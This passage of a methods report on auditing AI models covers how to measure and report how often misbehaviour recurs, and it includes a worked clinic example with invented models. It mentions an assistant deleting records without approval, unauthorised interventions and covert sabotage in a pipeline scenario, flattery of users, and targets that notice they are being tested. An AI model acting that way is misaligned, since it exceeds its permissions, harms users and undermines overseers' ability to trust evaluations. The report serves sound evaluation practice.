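The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, the evaluation framework Petri runs on, so testers can apply it to audit results. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduces a related framework that assesses how reliable the judges are while estimating the main result.

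Priors need care when there are few groups. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts the standard deviation between domains below about 0.2 on the logit scale with 95% probability. In the clinic example, the standard deviation between wordings is about 1 on the same scale. A tester who copied this prior for an audit with five wordings would be assuming in advance that wording hardly matters. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which should expose the problem.

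### Where the decomposition can mislead

When a behaviour is rare, there is little variance to divide. If the average rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 20 wordings run five times each will produce no hits, and the simple estimates of both variance components will then be zero. Agents often pose a related problem, because they succeed at most tasks either every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA. A model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model.

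The measurement scale also affects the estimated shares of variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance to prompt wording and its interactions when analysing raw scores, but 6.1% when using a logit scale.

A handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate of the spread between wordings. If five wordings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their rates follow a bell curve, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57, even if the tester knows each wording's rate exactly. With 20 wordings, the range narrows to 0.15 to 0.29. Clustered standard errors are more misleading when there are too few wordings. If a single wording is run 100 times, the deviations within its cluster cancel out, and the standard error comes out close to zero when it should be 0.205.

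Judges' scores pose a different problem, because variance treats the steps on a 10-point scale as equal distances. Suppose four runs of one wording all score 5, and four runs of another score 1, 1, 9 and 9. Both average 5, so the variance between wordings appears to be zero. Yet with a threshold of 7, the behaviour never recurs under the first wording and recurs in half the runs under the second. The ordinal model that Slater and colleagues used avoids the assumption of equal steps, but the tester still has to decide whether the average score or the recurrence rate matters.

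Variance components measured for one behaviour may not apply to another. Judges were the largest source of variance in Messing's AILuminate results, but MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, and differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance there. One faulty wording can also change which source appears largest. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A rewording that accidentally gives the clinic assistant permission to delete records could distort an audit's wording component in the same way.

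## What an audit report should state

How much an audit report needs to contain depends on its claims. One sound transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, but showing that an update fixed it requires repeated runs of the same scenarios on model snapshots from before and after the update.

Official guidance deals mainly with fixed benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduced a draft of voluntary practices from NIST, the US standards agency. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. But *Best Practice* doesn't cover red-teaming, agentic evaluations or propensity evaluations, which measure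 how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most alignment audits belong to at least one of these types, so testers have to adapt the advice.

### "This can occur"

The report should include the full transcript, with the system message, the tool results and any branches the auditor rolled back, so that readers can check whether the target misbehaved or the test went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute analyses transcripts as well as outcome statistics, partly because bugs sometimes stop an agent from completing a task. In an audit, a garbled tool result could similarly make a confused target look deceptive.

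The report should also state how many runs the tester searched and how they chose the transcript. These facts don't change whether the behaviour can occur, but readers will also guess how often it does, and one flag in 40 runs suggests a higher rate than one in 4,000.

Lynch and colleagues put all 240 transcripts from their pipeline scenario and all 260 from their fraud scenario in a public viewer, so readers can compare the case studies with the other runs. They also disclose that they chose the main case studies from transcripts in which the target doesn't mention being evaluated. A reader who didn't know this might take the lack of any mention as a sign that the target believed the scenario.

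Some transcripts are unsafe to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards could send the transcript to the developer and publish only the counts and a general description.

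Publishing a scenario can also spoil later tests, because future models may train on it. ISED proposes keeping part of a test set private and using it as a control. An auditing team could write several scenarios for one behaviour and publish half of them. If a later model behaves well only in the published scenarios, it has probably learned those scenarios rather than improved in general.

### "This recurs"

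A claim that a finding is robust needs new runs, and the run that discovered the finding doesn't count. The report should state the number of hits and trials, an uncertainty interval for the hit rate, the kind of repeat (re-score, resample or re-audit) and the rule for counting a hit.

An audit report should also account for runs that produced no score. If 6 of 20 runs fail and the judge flags 7 of the other 14, the rate is 50%, but counting the failures as clean runs would lower it to 35%. Slater and colleagues, for example, got no usable answer for 20 of 720 judgements on their yes-or-no rubric. They sent those requests again unchanged, recovered 19, and recorded the last as missing instead of as a "no".

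The tester should fix the number of runs and the counting rule in advance. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before gaining access to the model. It also warns that evaluators often tune a test on the same data they use for their reported results, and suggests using a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

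The tester can revise a seed instruction as often as they like, then freeze it and count only later runs. This gives a fair measure of how often the behaviour occurs in the tuned scenario. To find out whether the behaviour extends beyond that scenario, the tester needs new scenarios that nobody has tuned.

### "This survives rewording"

The report should state how many wordings the tester used and the rate for each, since an average can hide large differences. It should also state how the tester checked that the wordings were equivalent and how many rewordings failed the check.

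Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend similar reporting for benchmarks. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents often coped with real faults such as timeouts but could fail when an instruction was slightly reworded. These findings, which the researchers call preliminary, concern ability rather than misconduct.

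They also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of the same task, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. The study that tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy under 26 variations also recommends that evaluators vary their prompts and release their log files so that others can estimate the error.

### "This model is worse" and "this was fixed"

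Both claims compare two models. The audit should use the same scenarios, wordings, auditor and judge for both, and the report should identify the exact model snapshots and state whether anyone tuned the scenarios on one of them. The report should also give the difference between the models' scores with its confidence interval. Anthropic recommends reporting both of these, along with the standard error of the difference and the correlation between the models' scores, whenever evaluators compare models.

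For two independent counts, the statistician Robert Newcombe's method combines the Wilson limits. If the observed rates are p₁ and p₂, with limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the limits for the difference are

lower = p₁ − p₂ − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = p₁ − p₂ + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

In the pipeline scenario, the rate of unauthorised interventions fell by 55 percentage points (interval 25 to 73) from Claude Opus 4.6 (13 of 20 runs) to Opus 4.7 (2 of 20). From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 it fell by 15 points (interval −13 to 40). If a report described the second result only as "no significant change", readers wouldn't learn that the data are compatible with a large improvement.

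Calling a finding "fixed" is a stronger claim than calling it "less common". The report should give the highest rate consistent with the new results, which is 3.7% after 100 clean runs, and let readers judge whether that is low enough. It should also say whether the developer trained the new version on similar scenarios, if the tester knows.

### Models, prompts and settings

Whatever the claim, the report should name the auditor and the judge and include their prompts and settings. The International Network also asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to record the code version and which company served each model. The same model's abilities can differ materially between providers, for example because one has compressed the weights.

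An audit report can describe its judge briefly. For example, NIST (2025) describes a tool for detecting cheating in which three reviewer models each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and it reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

An audit report should give the judge's full prompt, including the stated purpose of the labels. In the mislabelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, this purpose affected the labels that Claude judges gave. So did the permitted answers. When the researchers added an option to decline, the share of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

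Slater and colleagues suggest piloting Petri studies with several auditor models. A report should include the pilot results even for auditors the tester didn't end up using, because choosing the auditor that finds the most is another form of selection. The tester should also disclose any ties to the developer, as ISED recommends.

### Two reports of the same finding

The clinic finding shows the difference these details make. All model names and figures are invented, with Aster 3 as the target. A weak report might read:

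> Our audit found that Aster 3 deletes clinic records without authorisation. The finding replicated in 80% of repeat tests and persisted when we rephrased the prompt. The problem is fixed in the latest version of Aster 3.

Each sentence has some basis. The 80% comes from re-scoring a single transcript. "Held up" means the target deleted a record at least once under each of three rewordings. The tester calls the problem fixed because the new version deleted nothing in five runs of the original request, but that result is compatible with a deletion rate of up to 43%.

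A sound report of the same finding could fit in a table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Aster 3 sometimes deletes conflicting duplicate records without asking. The September snapshot does so less often than the August one. |
| Search | 400 scenarios, one run each, 18 flagged with a score of 7 or higher. We chose this one because the deletion was permanent. |
| Transcript | Published in full, with all branches |
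| What counts as a hit | Any call to the delete tool before the manager has approved that deletion. We fixed this rule before the repeats. |
| Resamples, August snapshot | 11 of 20 from the point after the search results (34% to 74%) |
| Re-audits, August snapshot | 3 of 10 (11% to 60%). The target faced conflicting duplicates in 4 of the 10. |
| Rewording, August snapshot | 24 rewordings written, 20 passed a check of task, facts and permissions. 40 hits in 100 resamples, five per wording (27% to 53%). |
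| Hits per wording | None in 4 wordings, one in 3, two in 5, three in 5, four in 3 |
| September snapshot | Same 20 wordings, 12 hits in 100 (4% to 20%). No hits in 12 wordings. |
| Difference | 28 percentage points (18 to 38) |
| Auditor and judge | Birch 2 and Cedar 1. Prompts, settings and logs published. A program counted the hits in the resamples. |
| Severity | Permanent loss of a vaccination record, with no backup |
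| Signs of test recognition | The target mentioned a possible test in 1 of 10 re-audits and deleted nothing in that run. |
| Limits | One scenario, tuned on the August snapshot, which also wrote the earlier replies in the frozen conversation. One auditor. |

The tester calculates the intervals for the reworded runs by treating each wording as one data point. For each wording, the tester subtracts the September rate from the August rate. The 20 differences average 28 points, with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. The standard error of the average is therefore 21.9/√20, or 4.9, and the interval is 28 ± 2.09 × 4.9, or about 18 to 38. Ignoring the pairing of August and September rates would widen it to about 13 to 43.

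The sound report contradicts the claim that the problem was fixed, but also explains why the first tester believed it. With 12 of the 20 wordings, the September snapshot deleted nothing in five runs, so a tester who tried only one wording would probably have seen no deletions.

### Spending runs in stages

Repeated runs cost money, so testing every flagged scenario this thoroughly would be wasteful. A tester can run each flagged scenario a few times and save the remaining runs for findings that recur. The hypothetical audit of 1,050 scenarios, in which 50 have a 60% rate and the others a 2% rate, illustrates this.

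| Stage | What the tester does | New runs | What goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Runs each scenario once | 1,050 | About 50 flagged scenarios |
| Check | Re-scores and reads the flagged transcripts | 0 | Flags that hold up, here assumed to be all 50 |
| Screen | Runs each flagged scenario three more times | 150 | About 29 with at least one new hit |
| Estimate | Runs each of those 20 more times | 580 | The five most important findings |
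| Reword | Runs 20 wordings of each, five times per wording | 500 | |

The repeats take 1,230 runs, slightly more than the search. Running each of the 50 flagged scenarios 100 times would take 5,000 runs, and comparing the five main findings with another model snapshot would add 500. The International Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs to catch bugs before they become expensive, but it doesn't say which steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritize.

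Like the discovery run, the screening runs shouldn't count towards the final rate. A scenario with a 2% rate that happens to pass the screen has about one hit in its three screening runs, and adding those runs to the next 20 would give an expected rate of about 6%.

The 21 scenarios that drop out belong in the report too, described as not seen again in three runs rather than as refuted.

Short tests can be cheap. The team that tried 26 variations on 14 models collected about 12,000 answers in its final run for roughly $80. A long audit with three models costs far more per run, so some testers won't be able to repeat it. They can still write a sound report if they publish the transcript and claim only that the behaviour can occur.

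### Rare but severe failures

A recurrence threshold, such as publishing only findings that return in at least 20% of runs, would remove many false alarms but also some of the most important findings. Suppose a target flatters users in 60% of runs and, in another scenario, wipes a company's only backup in 1 of 300 new runs. The threshold would keep the flattery finding and discard the backup finding. The interval for the rate of backup loss is 0.06% to 1.9%, or roughly 60 to 1,900 lost backups if the same situation arises 100,000 times.

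It is better to report rate and severity separately. The Princeton researchers argue similarly for benchmarks, since a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. They have a model check each transcript against a list of constraints, quote the evidence for any violation and rate its severity. Using this method on a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which accuracy scores alone couldn't show.

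A severity of 10 isn't ten times as bad as a severity of 1 in any measurable sense, so multiplying rate by severity wouldn't be a reliable way to rank findings. The two findings also call for different remedies. More training might reduce the flattery, while requiring a person to approve every deletion could protect the backup.

Testers should not apply the three-run screen to severe findings, because it would miss a behaviour with a 5% rate 86% of the time. Severe findings still need a careful reading of the transcript and as many new runs as the tester can manage. If the backup is intact after all 300 new runs, the tester can publish the original transcript together with that result, which puts the rate below about 1.3%.

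### When the wording is the finding

A behaviour that disappears under most wordings may still matter, because the wording that triggers it can reveal its cause. If the clinic assistant's deletions cluster in requests that mention closing time, for example, a developer would want to know that deadlines make it careless.

But 20 wordings also differ in length, politeness and vocabulary, and one of these features may correlate with the deletions by chance. The tester should write new pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention a deadline, and run both versions. A deadline is a new fact, so this tests a change in meaning rather than a paraphrase. The report should then claim that deadlines make deletions more common, and give the difference with its interval.

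The average over wordings can also be the wrong figure. ISED distinguishes tests of a single attempt from tests of someone who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways to get a forbidden answer. Against such a person, the rate under the worst wording matters most. But the highest of many observed rates is partly luck. In the sample report, three wordings each led to deletions in four of five runs, but pooling with the prior from the earlier example lowers each one's estimated rate from 80% to 60%. The tester should rerun the worst wordings before reporting a figure for them.

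### Behaviour that recurs because it is a test

A finding can recur in every re-audit and under every wording because the target detects that each run is a test. More repeats won't rule this out if they all contain the same cues that they are tests.

The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model's output mentions a possible evaluation and to discuss how this could affect the result. Lynch and colleagues do both for the pipeline scenario. They report that only the two Gemini models produced such mentions in more than 2 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced them most often and also accounted for nearly all the covert sabotage, and they can't rule out a connection.

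A report should give the hit rate separately for runs in which the target says it may be in a test and runs in which it doesn't. Slater and colleagues found that most of their judges' scores for test awareness were at the bottom of the scale, but a low score doesn't show that the target believed the scenario.

An audit report should limit its claim to the simulated setting until someone has repeated the finding in more realistic conditions. The finding can still matter outside simulations, since a model may also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done during its cybersecurity exercise.
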